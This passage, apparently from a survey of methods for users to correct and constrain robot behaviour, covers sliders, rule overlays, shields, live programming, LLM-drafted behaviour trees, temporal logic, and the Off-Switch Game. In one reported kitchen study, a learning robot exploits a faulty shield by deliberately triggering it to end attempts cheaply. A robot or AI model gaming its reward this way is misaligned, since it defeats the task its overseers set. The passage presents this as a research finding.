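| Takeover | Watches closely and steers when needed | At once for that movement, after further training for the policy | As long as the newly trained policy stays in use |
| Approval | Judges many separate actions | Gradually, over repeated attempts | Until later feedback outweighs it |
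| Slider | Moves a control | Within a few time steps | Until someone moves it again |

A takeover requires the most from the user, who needs the skill to steer the robot as well as the patience to watch it. It also gives the robot the most information, since a few seconds of steering contain dozens of examples of what to do. Pressing "bad" takes almost no skill but rules out only what the robot just did. Sophie's teachers gave about three rewards for every four actions, which is reasonable for a half-hour game but not for a household appliance. Approval makes most sense when the user can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it, for instance because the robot has more joints than a person can control.

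Delay affects whether people believe that the robot is using their input. Many of Sophie's teachers saw no immediate response to their feedback, then a large improvement when Sophie started the task again. Someone who moves a slider for the painting robot sees the line get thicker straight away and can move the slider back if the line looks wrong. This is possible partly because the robot had already been trained in simulation and then fine-tuned for about three hours before any participant used it.

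Sliders are also the easiest to share and to undo. Two people in the same home can each have their own settings for a single policy, whereas takeovers by both would go into the same training data, and the arm might learn a compromise that neither wants. Users can't take the policy outside the sliders' range, so engineers can test that range before delivery. Two sliders with 11 positions each would give 121 combinations to check. Ten would give almost 26 billion, so engineers could test only a sample, even for a robot with fixed settings.

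## Rules and programs that users edit

A slider sets how much of something the robot does, such as how high it carries a cup. It can't express a condition, such as carrying the cup high only when the laptop is open. For that, a user needs a *symbolic representation*, in which names stand for the objects, situations and actions that matter to the robot. The owner of the coffee arm might see this rule on a screen:

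IF the cup is full AND a laptop is under the direct path, THEN take the detour

Each name refers to code that tests for a situation or carries out an action. The owner can read the rule before the arm moves, change "laptop" to "phone", or delete the rule and know what they have removed. A weight of −2 on the laptop feature could produce the same detour, but the owner would have to score both paths to know that.

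With most programming tools for robot users, the user writes out the whole sequence of actions. *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs* (2025) explains that this lets people decide how a robot does a task as well as what it achieves, but that novices find it hard to build a sequence from scratch. One way to avoid this difficulty is to start with a robot that can already do the task and let the user change parts of its behaviour.

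### Rules on top of a trained policy

Brawer, Ghose and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Policy Shaping for Human-Robot Collaboration with Transparent Matrix Overlays*, add rules to a policy without retraining it. At each step, the policy gives every available action a probability. A spoken command switches on an *overlay*, an if-then rule that adjusts those probabilities before the robot acts. A prohibitory overlay lowers the probability of the actions it covers. A simple version of the calculation is

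π′(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · (1 − m(s, a))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the trained policy assigns to action a in situation s. The number m is 0 when the rule does not affect the action and 1 when it forbids the action completely. A permissive overlay raises probabilities instead. A transfer overlay moves probability from one action to another, for example from doing a job to talking the person through it.

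The researchers' robot helps a person make breakfast. The main dish is cereal or one of six kinds of oatmeal, and the side dish is one of five microwaveable foods, which gives 35 possible meals. Suppose the oats are in the bowl and the trained policy favours pouring milk next. The person says "no dairy", and then, preferring to handle the liquids, "I'll do the pouring". With invented probabilities, the two rules work like this:

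| Next action | Trained policy | With "no dairy" | With both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour milk | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Pour water | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Fetch raisins | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ask the person to pour water | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The first rule removes the milk and rescales the remaining probabilities, so pouring water becomes the most likely action. The second rule moves the 0.75 probability of pouring water to a spoken request, so the robot asks the person to add the water.

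When several rules apply, the result can depend on how each one is worded. If the person had given the commands in the opposite order, the pouring rule would have moved 0.60 from "pour milk" to "ask the person to pour milk". A dairy rule that covered only the robot's own pouring would then have removed nothing, and the robot would have asked for milk. The result would have matched the table in either order if the dairy rule had covered every action involving dairy.

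Cancelling both rules restores the first column exactly, because the trained policy never changed. Overlays are therefore as easy to undo as CorrectVLA's stored offsets.

Brawer and colleagues demonstrated overlays on proof-of-concept cooking tasks, in simulation and on a physical robot. In three case studies, they compared the trained policy's predicted actions with the actions the robot took with overlays and corrective actions, and marked when each overlay was active. A simple language model matched the commands to rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. The commands followed fixed templates, so the demonstrations do not show how well the system would handle requests phrased differently.

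### Repairs by people who don't program

To give a useful command, a person has to know what went wrong and what would prevent it next time. Van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, asked whether people without technical training could work that out for a robot they were not watching. When the robot detects a failure, it sends out a picture of the kitchen and a list of what it has done so far, and asks for a rule. The software turns the answer into a *shield*, a filter between the policy and the robot that blocks or replaces actions known to fail. When the person suggests a different way of doing something, the shield computes

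refine(a) = a, if δ(s, a) is acceptable
refine(a) = c(s, a), otherwise

where δ(s, a) is the situation that action a would lead to, and c(s, a) is the person's suggestion. If the policy chooses "fetch a tomato slice" and there are slices on the shelf, the action goes through. If there are none, the robot fetches a whole tomato and chops it.

Twenty-eight people recruited online, with little or no programming experience, each looked at three failures of a simulated kitchen robot:

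| What went wrong | Rule needed | Understood the failure | Gave a correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tomato slices have run out | Fetch a tomato and chop it | 79% | 71% |
| The wheat flour has run out | Use almond flour | 71% | 61% |
| The robot gets stuck on a carpet while delivering coffee | Never move onto carpet | 82% | 61% |

Participants first wrote their rules as ordinary sentences, then tried to build them from on-screen blocks. Even people whose sentences were correct struggled with the blocks.

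Unlike an overlay, a shield in this system comes with retraining. The robot practises in the changed kitchen while the shield filters its actions, so that its policy can adapt to the repair. With a correct shield for the missing tomato slices, it learned about 30% faster than without one. With the flour shield, it learned the task in 104 attempts on average, whereas without a shield it had not learned it reliably after 500. Without a carpet shield, the robot never learned to deliver the coffee, because the reward for stepping onto the carpet was no lower than for any other step. An engineer could correct that by adding a carpet penalty to the reward function, but learning then took 25% more attempts than with the shield. All the experiments used small grids, in which every action worked as intended unless the kitchen had changed. The researchers constructed the shields themselves, so the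 experiments did not test automatic translation from sentences.

Van Waveren and colleagues also built shields from participants' wrong answers. One person suggested that the robot fetch a plate and then a tomato slice. Fetching the tomato slice was the action that had failed, so it triggered the shield again and the robot got caught in a loop. The robot then learned to seek out the loop, because triggering the shield counted as a single step and ended the attempt, which took fewer steps than looking for a better solution. A large penalty for triggering the shield stopped this. The researchers suggest that a robot could also count how many times in a row a shield has intervened, and ask for more help when the count gets high.

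Another remedy is to ask several people. If each has a 65% chance of giving a correct rule, and they answer independently, the majority of five people will be right about 76% of the time. A real vote could do better, since the correct answers in the study were similar to one another and the wrong ones varied. Software that grouped the answers by the words they contained correctly classified 83% of them as right or wrong. But it put 11 of the 29 wrong answers among the right ones, so other people would probably have to check the rules before the robot used them.

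### Programming while the robot runs

*Situated Live Programming for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Senft, Zinn and colleagues, 2021) presents a system for *live programming*, in which users change a program while it is running. A person standing next to the robot can write one rule, see what happens and then write another. The user draws coloured zones with a finger or pen on video from a camera on the robot's arm, and picks conditions and actions from menus. Under a typical rule, the robot moves any bolt it detects in the green zone to a box in the yellow zone, including bolts that arrive later.

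Ten engineering students, all with some programming experience, used the system to sort parts, pack kits and assemble pieces with the robot. In the assembly task, the robot had to bring over two parts, wait while the person bolted them together, and then put the result on a grid. Many wrote a rule for bringing the parts, assembled them while the robot was still working, and only then wrote the rule for placing the result. Everyone finished, although half needed the experimenter to put some objects back because a rule had an effect they didn't intend.

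Participants then repeated the assembly, writing all the rules before the robot moved. Nine of the ten succeeded without a reset. They had just solved the same task, so this doesn't show that planning ahead works better than live programming. Several said they had needed the live version to discover the steps, and one called writing all the rules without doing the task first "a little bit overwhelming".

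Participants rated the system's usability at 75.8 out of 100, a good score. But the participants were students, and the study did not compare the system with other ways of programming the robot.

Some programs were useless once the task was over. One participant drew a small zone and dragged it from object to object to show the robot what to pick up next, which is closer to controlling the robot directly than to programming it. Others deleted each rule as soon as they no longer needed it. A rule in this system can therefore last for one movement, or for years if the user leaves it in place.

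The menus also caused a misunderstanding. One participant wrote a rule with the condition "if holder is not in yellow zone" and an action that moved a holder there from the green zone. The participant wanted the robot to move every holder that wasn't there yet, but the software interpreted the condition as "if there is no holder in the yellow zone". With three holders waiting, the robot would therefore stop after moving one, because the condition would then be false. Senft and colleagues suggest that the menus should spell out such conditions in full, even though this would make the rules longer.

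### Editing a teammate's decision tree

These systems let users add rules to a robot's behaviour. If the whole policy is a set of rules, users can also edit what the robot has learned. One such policy is a *decision tree*, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the situation, such as whether the pot is full. Each final branch, or leaf, lists the actions to choose from and their probabilities.

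Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, trained decision trees by reinforcement learning to play Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. Fifty people, ten in each condition, played four rounds in each of two kitchens with a simulated teammate. What happened between rounds depended on the condition:

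- The person could edit the tree, by changing its questions, its actions or their probabilities, and add branches up to four questions deep.
- The software trained the tree for five more minutes, using the person's recent play, and showed the person the result.
- The person could look at the tree but not change it.
- The person could neither see nor change the tree.
- The teammate was a neural network, which the person could neither see nor change.

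In one kitchen, a barrier separated the cooks, so they had to pass each other ingredients. In the other, they could work separately, but they had a reason to cooperate because soups with mixed ingredients earned more.

In the second kitchen, people who edited the tree scored significantly higher than people in the other three tree conditions, and their scores improved over the four rounds. They also found the teamwork more fluent than did people whose tree had retrained itself or was hidden. In the kitchen with the barrier, editing made no significant difference, and teams with the neural network scored higher than all the others. Several people who edited the tree still beat the best neural-network team in the last two rounds. Paleja and colleagues think that many of the people who edited were still adjusting to their teammate, since the group's scores fell after the first round and then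 rose.

Another possible reason is that the trees started at different levels. During training with a simulated partner, the tree for the barrier kitchen scored 315 on average, compared with 403 for the neural network. The tree for the other kitchen scored only 171, compared with 295, so people had more room to improve it. In that kitchen, the teams with an edited tree and the teams with the neural network did not differ significantly, although ten people per group is too few to conclude that they were equal. No group came near the 408 points that two simple scripted cooks earned by sharing ingredients.

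Seeing the tree without being able to edit it had no measurable effect on the score. A readable policy may help people understand a robot, but in this game any benefit came from being able to edit the policy.

The benefit was also uneven, with people familiar with decision trees improving more in the second kitchen. Usability ratings averaged 58 out of 100 but varied widely, with some above 75 and others below 35. The starting trees had only two or three leaves, and their questions were about things like which ingredient a cook was holding. A tree that controlled a physical arm from camera images would need far more questions, or other software to answer a few high-level ones. Participants also made their changes during pauses of unlimited length, so the study didn't test how well people could edit a rule while a robot was carrying something.

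### Programs drafted by language models

Someone who can't write a program may still be able to spot what is wrong with one. In several systems from 2026, a language model writes the first draft and the user checks it, changes it or asks for another.

The draft is often a *behaviour tree*, which organises a whole task, whereas a decision tree picks a single action. The leaves of a behaviour tree are checks, such as "no laptop under the direct path", and actions, such as "take the direct path". The nodes above them control the order in which they run. A *sequence* node runs its branches one after another and stops if one fails, and a *fallback* node tries its branches in turn until one succeeds. The coffee arm's tree could contain a fallback node whose first branch is a sequence of the laptop check and the direct path, and whose second branch is the detour. If a laptop is in the way, the check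 fails, so the sequence fails and the fallback node moves on to the detour.

The software normally runs through the tree many times a second, so the arm can also change course if someone puts a laptop down after the movement has started. To protect phones too, the owner adds a second check in front of "take the direct path" without changing the rest of the tree.

*Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) offers the best evidence that people improve such drafts. Its editor, BETR-GUI, has an AI assistant that suggests trees, which users check and rearrange by dragging and dropping. The assistant combines a language model with three older techniques: planning, genetic programming (which mutates and recombines trees and keeps the best) and Bayesian optimisation (which tunes settings in a small number of trials). In a study with 60 participants, people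 working with the assistant performed significantly better than people working alone or the assistant working alone.

A readable draft can still be wrong. The owner can see from the label "path is clear" what the check is for, but the code behind it may ignore anything lower than 10 cm, including a laptop. *RoboCritics* (2026) deals with this by examining the robot's movements as well as its program. The user describes a task, and the language model writes the program. The software then runs it and applies the user's choice of *critics*, automatic checks based on expert knowledge, to the resulting trajectory. The language model revises the program in response, and the user watches the new version in simulation before it goes to the physical robot. A critic that measured the distance between the cup and the laptop would catch the faulty check without anybody reading the code.

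*SkillComposer* (2026) also tests what the language model writes before the user relies on it. People with little or no experience of programming or robots used plain language to program a feeding robot to rearrange objects on a table, prepare a meal and feed a person. The system saves useful pieces of program as *macros* that later programs can reuse. A mistake in a macro affects every program that uses it, but correcting the macro removes the mistake from all of them.

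Language models share one weakness with the participants in the kitchen study. According to *Robo-Blocks* (2026), earlier research found that language models write robot programs reasonably well as text but struggle to build complete programs out of blocks. Blocks are meant to make programs easier for beginners to read and edit, so the best format for the user may not be the best one for a language model to draft in. Some recent systems also require these drafts to meet conditions written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules over time.

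### When the names don't match the room

A rule works only if the robot can tell when its conditions are true. Suppose the owner puts the laptop in a felt sleeve and the camera software no longer recognises it. The rule is still what the owner wants, but nothing triggers it, so the robot carries the cup over the laptop.

Senft and colleagues trained their object detector on eight hand-labelled objects. Developers could add new objects, actions and states such as "assembled", but users could not. The researchers propose letting a user show the robot an unfamiliar object from several angles, using the camera on its arm. The user would also have to specify what the robot can do with the object and the object's possible states. Brawer and colleagues located ingredients by colour, which works in a specially prepared kitchen but could confuse two foods of the same colour.

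Software that drafts behaviour trees has had the same difficulty. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) explains that earlier systems often worked from a list of objects prepared in advance. Its own system generates the tree directly from camera images. In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (2026), the language model also writes the code for the individual checks and actions that the tree connects, so an owner could ask for a check that no designer had thought of. Unlike the checks that come with a robot, which a designer has usually tested, a newly written check would be untested.

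### Rules that conflict

The more rules a robot has, the more often two of them will apply at once. The live programming system checks all the conditions twice a second. If more than one rule is ready, the tablet prompts the user to choose which should go first and whether the system should remember that choice. The user settles only the conflicts that occur. This suits a worker who already has the tablet in hand, but the owner of a coffee arm may be in another room when the prompt appears. One participant wanted the interface to anticipate conflicts, and Senft and colleagues suggest that future versions could predict them by analysing the rules.

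Their software also stops checking conditions while the robot is moving. If a laptop appeared halfway through a delivery, a rule about laptops would not take effect until the cup had arrived. The researchers suggest that future versions should record how urgent each rule is and whether it may interrupt a movement.

Overlays need no such message, because the robot can calculate the combined effect of the rules. If each overlay multiplies the probabilities, a complete prohibition overrides any preference, since zero times anything is zero. (A designer could use the same arithmetic for safety rules that users can't override.) But if a user forbids milk, water and raisins in the breakfast example, the robot has no permitted action left. The designer has to provide a default for such cases, such as waiting or asking which rule to drop.

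### Conditions that nobody named

A rule about laptops doesn't protect a tablet. As with gaps in FLEX's feature list, the owner may not notice the omission until a tablet is on the desk. But the owner can find the word "laptop" in the rule and change it to "electronics", if the robot can recognise electronics.

A rule that is too narrow can also appear to work. In the carpet task, van Waveren and colleagues built one shield from a participant's wrong answer, which told the robot to move one tile down, one right and one up. The robot with this shield learned faster and earned more reward than the robot with the correct one. Its first detour put it back on the carpet, which triggered the shield again, and the second detour happened to end at the delivery point. In a larger kitchen, the same three moves could take the robot further from its goal.

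The rule worked in the only kitchen the participant had seen, which had one carpet. Van Waveren and colleagues suggest testing each repair in a set of scenarios before the robot keeps it. For the coffee arm, software could try an owner's new rule on simulated desks with the laptop on the left, on the right and missing. A rule that told the arm to "move left 30 cm" would fail when the laptop was on the left, and the owner could correct it before the arm next served coffee.

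## Rules over time written in temporal logic

An if-then rule picks an action based on the situation at one moment. The owner of the coffee arm may instead care about the whole delivery, requiring that the cup eventually reach the desk and never pass over the laptop. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for such requirements. Given a formula in this language, planning software can search for behaviour that satisfies it before the robot moves.

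### Always and eventually

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) starts from statements that are true or false at any moment, such as "at desk" or "over laptop". It joins them with "and" (written ∧), "or" and "not" (¬), and adds operators for time. F, for "eventually", means that a statement holds now or at some later moment. G, for "always" or "globally", means that it holds now and at every later moment. The coffee rule becomes

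F(at desk) ∧ G(not over laptop)

G(not over laptop) bans the arm from the space above the laptop forever, even with an empty gripper. G(cup full → not over laptop) is closer to what the owner wants. Operators can also be nested. GF(at charger) makes a robot keep returning to its charger, because at every moment there must be another visit still to come.

Small differences in a formula can change its meaning. F(cup full ∧ F(at desk)) seems to mean "fill the cup, then go to the desk", but it also allows the arm to visit the desk with an empty cup first. Ruling that out requires the operator U ("until"), as in (not at desk) U (cup full).

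*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives a formula for a mobile robot that should, among other things, avoid an epoxy floor. The formula mistakenly expresses this requirement as ¬G(epoxy), which means only that the robot must not be on the epoxy all the time, so a robot that stepped off it once would comply. The correct expression is G(¬epoxy), which means that the robot must never be on the epoxy.

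### From a formula to a plan

In the standard method, software first turns the formula into an *automaton*, a diagram whose states record progress. The coffee rule needs two states, "not delivered" and "delivered", and no arrow in the diagram allows a move over the laptop.

The software also needs a model of what the robot can do. Suppose the arm's model has four places: the counter, the air above the laptop, the edge of the desk and the drop-off point on the desk. From the counter, the arm can reach the drop-off point through either of the other two places. The software pairs each place with each state of progress, and links two pairs if the arm can make the move and the automaton allows it. It then searches these links for a route:

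(counter, not delivered) → (edge, not delivered) → (drop-off, delivered)

LTL formulas describe behaviour that never ends, so the route has to finish in a loop that the robot can repeat indefinitely. Here, that loop can be the arm resting at the drop-off point.

The formula forbids crossing the laptop, whereas a weighted reward allows it if the detour is long enough. With a laptop weight of −2, the arm crossed the laptop in the test office because the detour was too long. With the formula, it would take the detour however long it was, and if a chair blocked the edge of the desk, it would stay at the counter. If several routes satisfy the formula, the software can still choose the quickest.

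The main difficulty is computing time. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, although Tumova and colleagues note that it is usually much smaller in practice. Planning gets harder if an action can have several outcomes or if people move things around. The software then treats the task as a game against the environment and looks for a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. Many systems keep the computation manageable by accepting only certain kinds of formula.

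### What the guarantee depends on

Engineers call such a plan "correct by construction". Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis from Brown University, explains that the plan is correct only relative to the formula, the link between its words and real objects, and the model of the robot's actions. Any of the three can fail on the way to the desk:

- If someone wrote ¬G(over laptop) instead of G(¬over laptop), the arm could cross the laptop and still satisfy the formula.
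- If the camera software doesn't recognise a laptop in a felt sleeve, "over laptop" stays false while the cup passes above it.
- If the model assumes that the gripper never slips, the proof doesn't cover a cup that slips.

Engineers can relax the third assumption by planning for disturbances. But they may not know how strong the disturbances will be, and if they assume the worst, they may find no plan that works. For an underwater robot, two researchers who co-wrote the tutorial built software that looks for the plan that tolerates the strongest currents and calculates how strong those currents can be. An operator can compare that figure with the day's conditions before launching the robot.

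### Measuring the margin

LTL can't distinguish a cup that clears the laptop by a centimetre from one that clears it by a metre. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) can, because it compares measurements with thresholds. It can also set time limits, so that F with the interval [0, 30] means "within 30 seconds". The rule "always stay at least 0.20 m from the laptop" is

G(d − 0.20 ≥ 0)

where d is the distance in metres. The quantity d − 0.20 is the *margin* at one moment, which researchers call robustness. The margin of a G rule over a whole trip is the smallest margin at any moment, and that of an F rule is the largest. When "and" joins two rules, the smaller of their margins counts.

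Suppose the cup's measured distances are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15 m. The margins are 0.15, 0.05 and −0.05 m, so the margin for the trip is −0.05 m. The negative sign means that the arm broke the rule, in this case by 5 cm.

The score depends only on the worst moment, so an arm that held the cup 0.15 m from the laptop for a full minute would also score −0.05. Combining rules raises the same problem of units as one-at-a-time learning. If the cup tilts by 8 degrees and the limit is 10, the software compares a margin of 2 degrees with one of −0.05 m, unless a designer scales the measurements first.

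A planner can search for the path with the largest margin. This gives the arm some room for error, whereas a plan that only just satisfies the rule can fail if the arm wobbles slightly.

### From ordinary language to a formula

Few owners will write formulas such as G(d − 0.20 ≥ 0). One early alternative was LTLMoP, a toolkit that Finucane, Jing and Kress-Gazit presented in 2010. Users stated a robot's goals in *structured English*, a restricted form of English that software can convert into temporal logic. Other researchers built a graphical editor for the same purpose.

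Sometimes no plan satisfies what the user asked for, and the user can't learn from a bare refusal what to change. On the four-place map, "never pass the edge of the desk" and "never pass over the laptop" each block one of the two routes, so together they leave none. A useful explanation would name that pair of rules. Tumova and colleagues point out that a refusal can also occur because the model may understate what the robot can do, or because the search may miss a plan that exists. Fainekos proposed in 2011 that software should revise an impossible formula until it becomes feasible. Others have looked for the plan that breaks the rules least, or for a missing skill that would make the task possible.

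Language models removed the need for restricted English. In LIMP, which Quartey and three co-authors developed, a user might ask a robot to take a green plush toy to a whiteboard and watch out for another robot in front of the toy. A language model first writes an ordinary LTL formula, then rewrites it using three actions the robot can perform: going near something, picking it up and releasing it. The model describes each object by its relations to others, as in "the yellow cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove". Vision models find every candidate in images the robot took earlier, and the software discards those that don't fit the description. The planner then marks goal and forbidden areas on a map and finds a path.

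Before planning, LIMP shows the user the objects it extracted and an English description of the task, which a fixed procedure, not a language model, generates from the automaton. If the user disagrees, the language model tries again. Users can also inspect where the software located each object, but they cannot correct a misidentified one, although such mistakes were the main source of error in that stage. "Left of" could also be misinterpreted, because LIMP judges it from the origin of its map and a user facing the other way would mean the opposite side.

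### Reading the formula back

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, September 2026) presents a system for writing STL that centres on this kind of check. A language model turns a request into a formula, and a separate step turns the formula back into plain language. The user approves that text or says what is wrong with it, for up to ten rounds. This second step isn't given the original request, so it can't hide a mistake by repeating what the user asked for.

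In one example, the request is that a projector blind remain closed for the next five minutes. The model writes F where it should have written G, and the formula is translated back as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". Someone who has never heard of temporal logic can see the mistake. After one correction, the model writes G.

In the user study, participants supplied 40 requirements and worked through each one with seven language models, making 280 sessions. They approved a formula in 202 of them, or 72%. The result depended heavily on the model:

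| Translating model | Sessions ending in approval | Average corrections per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3 of 40 | 7.43 |
| 3 billion | 20 of 40 | 4.55 |
| 7 billion | 25 of 40 | 3.73 |
| Four stronger models | 154 of 160 | 0.64 |

The weakest model often produced the same wrong formula again after a correction. With the stronger ones, most requests needed no correction at all.

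These figures count approvals, and a user can approve a wrong formula. The evidence on correctness comes from larger tests in which an automated judge played the user. The strongest models got about 89% of 500 requirements right at the first attempt, and the judge eventually approved 99%. Experts checked 634 formulas that the automated process had approved and found 629 correct. But the judge was unusually strict. When Ye and Yin made it accept 10% of wrong formulas, the approval rate for the 7-billion-parameter model reached 92%, while the share of correct formulas fell from 76% to 62.5%. A user who approves formulas in a hurry would have the same effect.

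The published examples include mistakes of both kinds. One request was for a car's hazard lights to start flashing within half a second whenever the driver presses the switch or the car places an emergency call. The judge approved a formula that, as printed, has no G in front, so it applies only to a press or call at the first moment. In another case, the model wrote a correct rule for when solar generation is greater than household demand. But in all ten rounds, the text read back to the simulated user said "not equal to" instead of "greater than", so the user kept rejecting a correct formula.

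Approving a rule also doesn't settle which real objects its words refer to. Ye and Yin note that the phrase "a blue ball" doesn't specify which of a robot's sensor readings count as one. An owner can approve the rule "keep the cup away from the laptop" and still differ from the software on whether a tablet with a keyboard counts as a laptop.

### Monitoring the margin and replanning

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, University of Maryland, 2026) also keeps the formula active while the robot carries out the task. A vision-language model writes one STL formula for the whole instruction, using a fixed list of measurable conditions. Software then splits the formula into stages, such as opening a drawer, picking up a bowl and putting the bowl in the drawer. It copies every "always" rule into every stage, so that a rule about the laptop still applies after the robot has picked up the cup.

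During each stage, a controller follows a planned path but leaves it when doing so increases the margin. It looks 1.6 seconds ahead and replans ten times a second. A monitor calls the vision-language model again if a safety margin falls too low or a stage runs out of time. The model receives the original formula, recent images and a record of the margins, then writes a new plan.

The controller needs a formula whose value changes smoothly, and taking the smallest of several numbers doesn't provide that. It therefore uses an average weighted heavily towards the smallest margin:

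smooth min(m) = Σ mᵢ exp(−30mᵢ) / Σ exp(−30mᵢ)

For the margins 0.15, 0.05 and −0.05, this approximation gives about −0.045 instead of −0.05. It always overestimates the margin. If the closest distance had been 0.198 m, the true margin would be −0.002, but the approximation would give about +0.008, and the controller would count a slight violation as success. A designer could allow for this by setting the threshold a little higher than the owner's real limit.

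Torshizi and colleagues tested STeP on 49 simulated tasks with added requirements, such as keeping out of an area, waiting for a set time or leaving certain objects untouched. They compared it with SmolVLA, a small VLA, and with a version of their system in which the vision-language model wrote a cost function directly instead of a formula.

| | STeP | Cost function, no formula | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
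| Completed the task | 88% | 27% | 35% |
| Broke at least one requirement | 20% | 55% | 53% |
| Completed it and kept every requirement | 80% | 20% | 14% |

Much of STeP's advantage comes from completing more tasks. Among completed tasks, it met every requirement in about 91% (80/88), compared with 74% for the cost-function version and 40% for SmolVLA. The comparison with SmolVLA is uneven because STeP read the exact positions of objects from the simulator, while SmolVLA worked from camera images. On a physical arm, where STeP located objects with a camera, it still beat the cost-function version on all four kinds of task, by up to 45 percentage points.

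STeP succeeded 82% of the time on ordinary tasks without extra requirements, compared with 97% for the VLA π0.5. STeP did better than π0.5 in most tests where the researchers moved the objects or changed the task.

In another test, the robot had to close a drawer blocked by a ketchup bottle. The first attempt ran out of time, and the record showed that the drawer had stopped moving while still open. With up to three calls for a new plan, STeP removed the bottle and closed the drawer in 11 of 20 trials. Without the record, it succeeded in 4. The record contained images and joint positions as well as margins, so the test doesn't show how much the margins contributed.

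Because the controller looks only 1.6 seconds ahead, a distant deadline hardly affects it. It can wait if it is early, but it can do little to catch up if it is late. The user also cannot approve the formula before the robot acts on it. Adding the plain-language check from Ye and Yin's system would be a natural next step.

### When people relax their own rules

Both systems try to capture a person's rules accurately and enforce them, but people may not know the drawbacks of their rules. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* with 31 people who set traffic rules for a transport robot in a simulated factory. Participants drew roads, speed-limit zones and areas to avoid on a map. An area to avoid means the same as G(not in area), though participants did not write temporal logic.

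Participants drew an average of 21 rules each. The software then showed them up to 20 pairs of routes for the same job, and they chose the route they preferred from each pair. One was the best route so far, which at first was a route that obeyed every rule as far as possible. The other usually broke a rule, and the screen listed its duration and the rules it broke.

The software used each choice to estimate how much time a rule was worth. It scored a route as

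cost = time + φ · w

where φ counts the map segments on which the route breaks each rule and w is the penalty per segment, in seconds. (Following a road earned a small bonus.) Suppose obeying the rules takes 60 seconds, and a shortcut takes 45 seconds but crosses three segments of a forbidden area. Choosing the shortcut implies that 45 + 3w is at most 60, so the rule is worth at most 5 seconds per segment to that person. Refusing it implies at least 5. At the end, the software kept the strictest penalties that fitted the answers.

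Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative, and on average they preferred an alternative to the original route for 62% of the jobs they saw. Jobs took 1.81 times as long under the original rules as they would have with no rules, and 1.55 times as long under the revised rules. People whose original rules slowed the robot most gained the most from the revision, and newcomers gained more than people who had used the system before.

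This is direct evidence that the rules people write in advance differ from the ones they want once they see the consequences, but weaker evidence that the revised rules were better overall. The software began with the strictest interpretation of the rules and could only relax it, so any change was likely to save time. The study had no real pedestrians who might have minded a robot cutting through their area, and 24 of the participants came from an engineering faculty. The robot also became slightly less predictable, because the relaxed rules allowed it more routes.

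Nearly half the participants wanted to edit their rules directly during this stage, which the system didn't allow. Some had rejected a route because it broke a major rule and a minor one, and they had no way to say that breaking only the minor rule would have been fine. Wilde and colleagues did not test whether people would have done just as well by seeing the routes and redrawing the map themselves. They also limit the idea to non-mandatory rules, since users shouldn't be able to override a safety regulation because they are in a hurry.

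### Degree and style

The factory study turned strict rules into weighted ones because participants cared about how much time a rule added. A plain formula can't express that trade-off. Under G(d − 0.20 ≥ 0), a cup that comes within 0.19 m for an instant breaks the rule, while one that stays at 0.21 m for the whole trip keeps it, even though few owners would see much difference. Designers can give parts of an STL formula different priorities, or have the planner look for the smallest violation. Both approaches require someone to choose numbers, as a reward function does.

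"Even further away" is easier to handle because the software can raise the threshold from 0.20 to 0.30 m, but it still has to determine how much further the owner meant. LIMP has the same problem with "near". A designer can fix the distance for every task, or the language model can estimate it from the instruction.

Style is harder to specify because a formula needs a measurable quantity. "Don't jerk the cup" could become an upper limit on acceleration, but "carry it gracefully" has no obvious measurement. A designer could train a network on ranked video clips to score gracefulness, as Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati did for softness, and then require the score to stay above a threshold. The planner could guarantee a high score, but not that the owner would find the movement graceful. Software can also learn formulas from examples of good and bad behaviour, which helps when people recognise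 what they want but can't describe it.

A planner can combine a formula with a weighted reward, treating the formula as a strict limit and using the reward to choose among the paths that satisfy it. The coffee arm could have a formula that keeps a full cup at least 0.20 m from the laptop, and sliders or learned weights for speed, height and smoothness. If the owner later asked for gentler deliveries, the software could change those weights without changing the formula.

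## Which corrections a robot should follow

Most of the methods so far assume that the robot should act on a correction. But people push clumsily, and a stored correction can make later attempts fail when they would otherwise have succeeded. An owner may also ask for something dangerous, or two owners may want opposite things. Whether the robot should comply depends on what information the person has that its software lacks, and on how often the person is wrong.

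### Why an uncertain robot should ask

The main formal argument for deferring to people comes from *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a game between a person and a robot defined in the 2016 paper of the same name by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the person's weights, θ, but only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities by watching what the person does.

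Because the players share a reward, both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns. This can make an inefficient demonstration the best one. In one example, a map has two areas of high reward. An expert who heads straight for one of them teaches the robot little about the other, while a path that visits both gives it a much better estimate of the reward. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games and reports the same kind of teaching in larger problems.

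*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a later paper from the CIRL team, applies the idea to a single decision. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it continue or switches it off.

Suppose the coffee arm could close the laptop and slide it aside before a delivery. There is a 60% chance that the owner would find this helpful, which is worth +10, and a 40% chance that it would interrupt important work, which is worth −20. Stopping is worth 0. If the owner never errs, the three options are worth

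act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

stop: 0

ask: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

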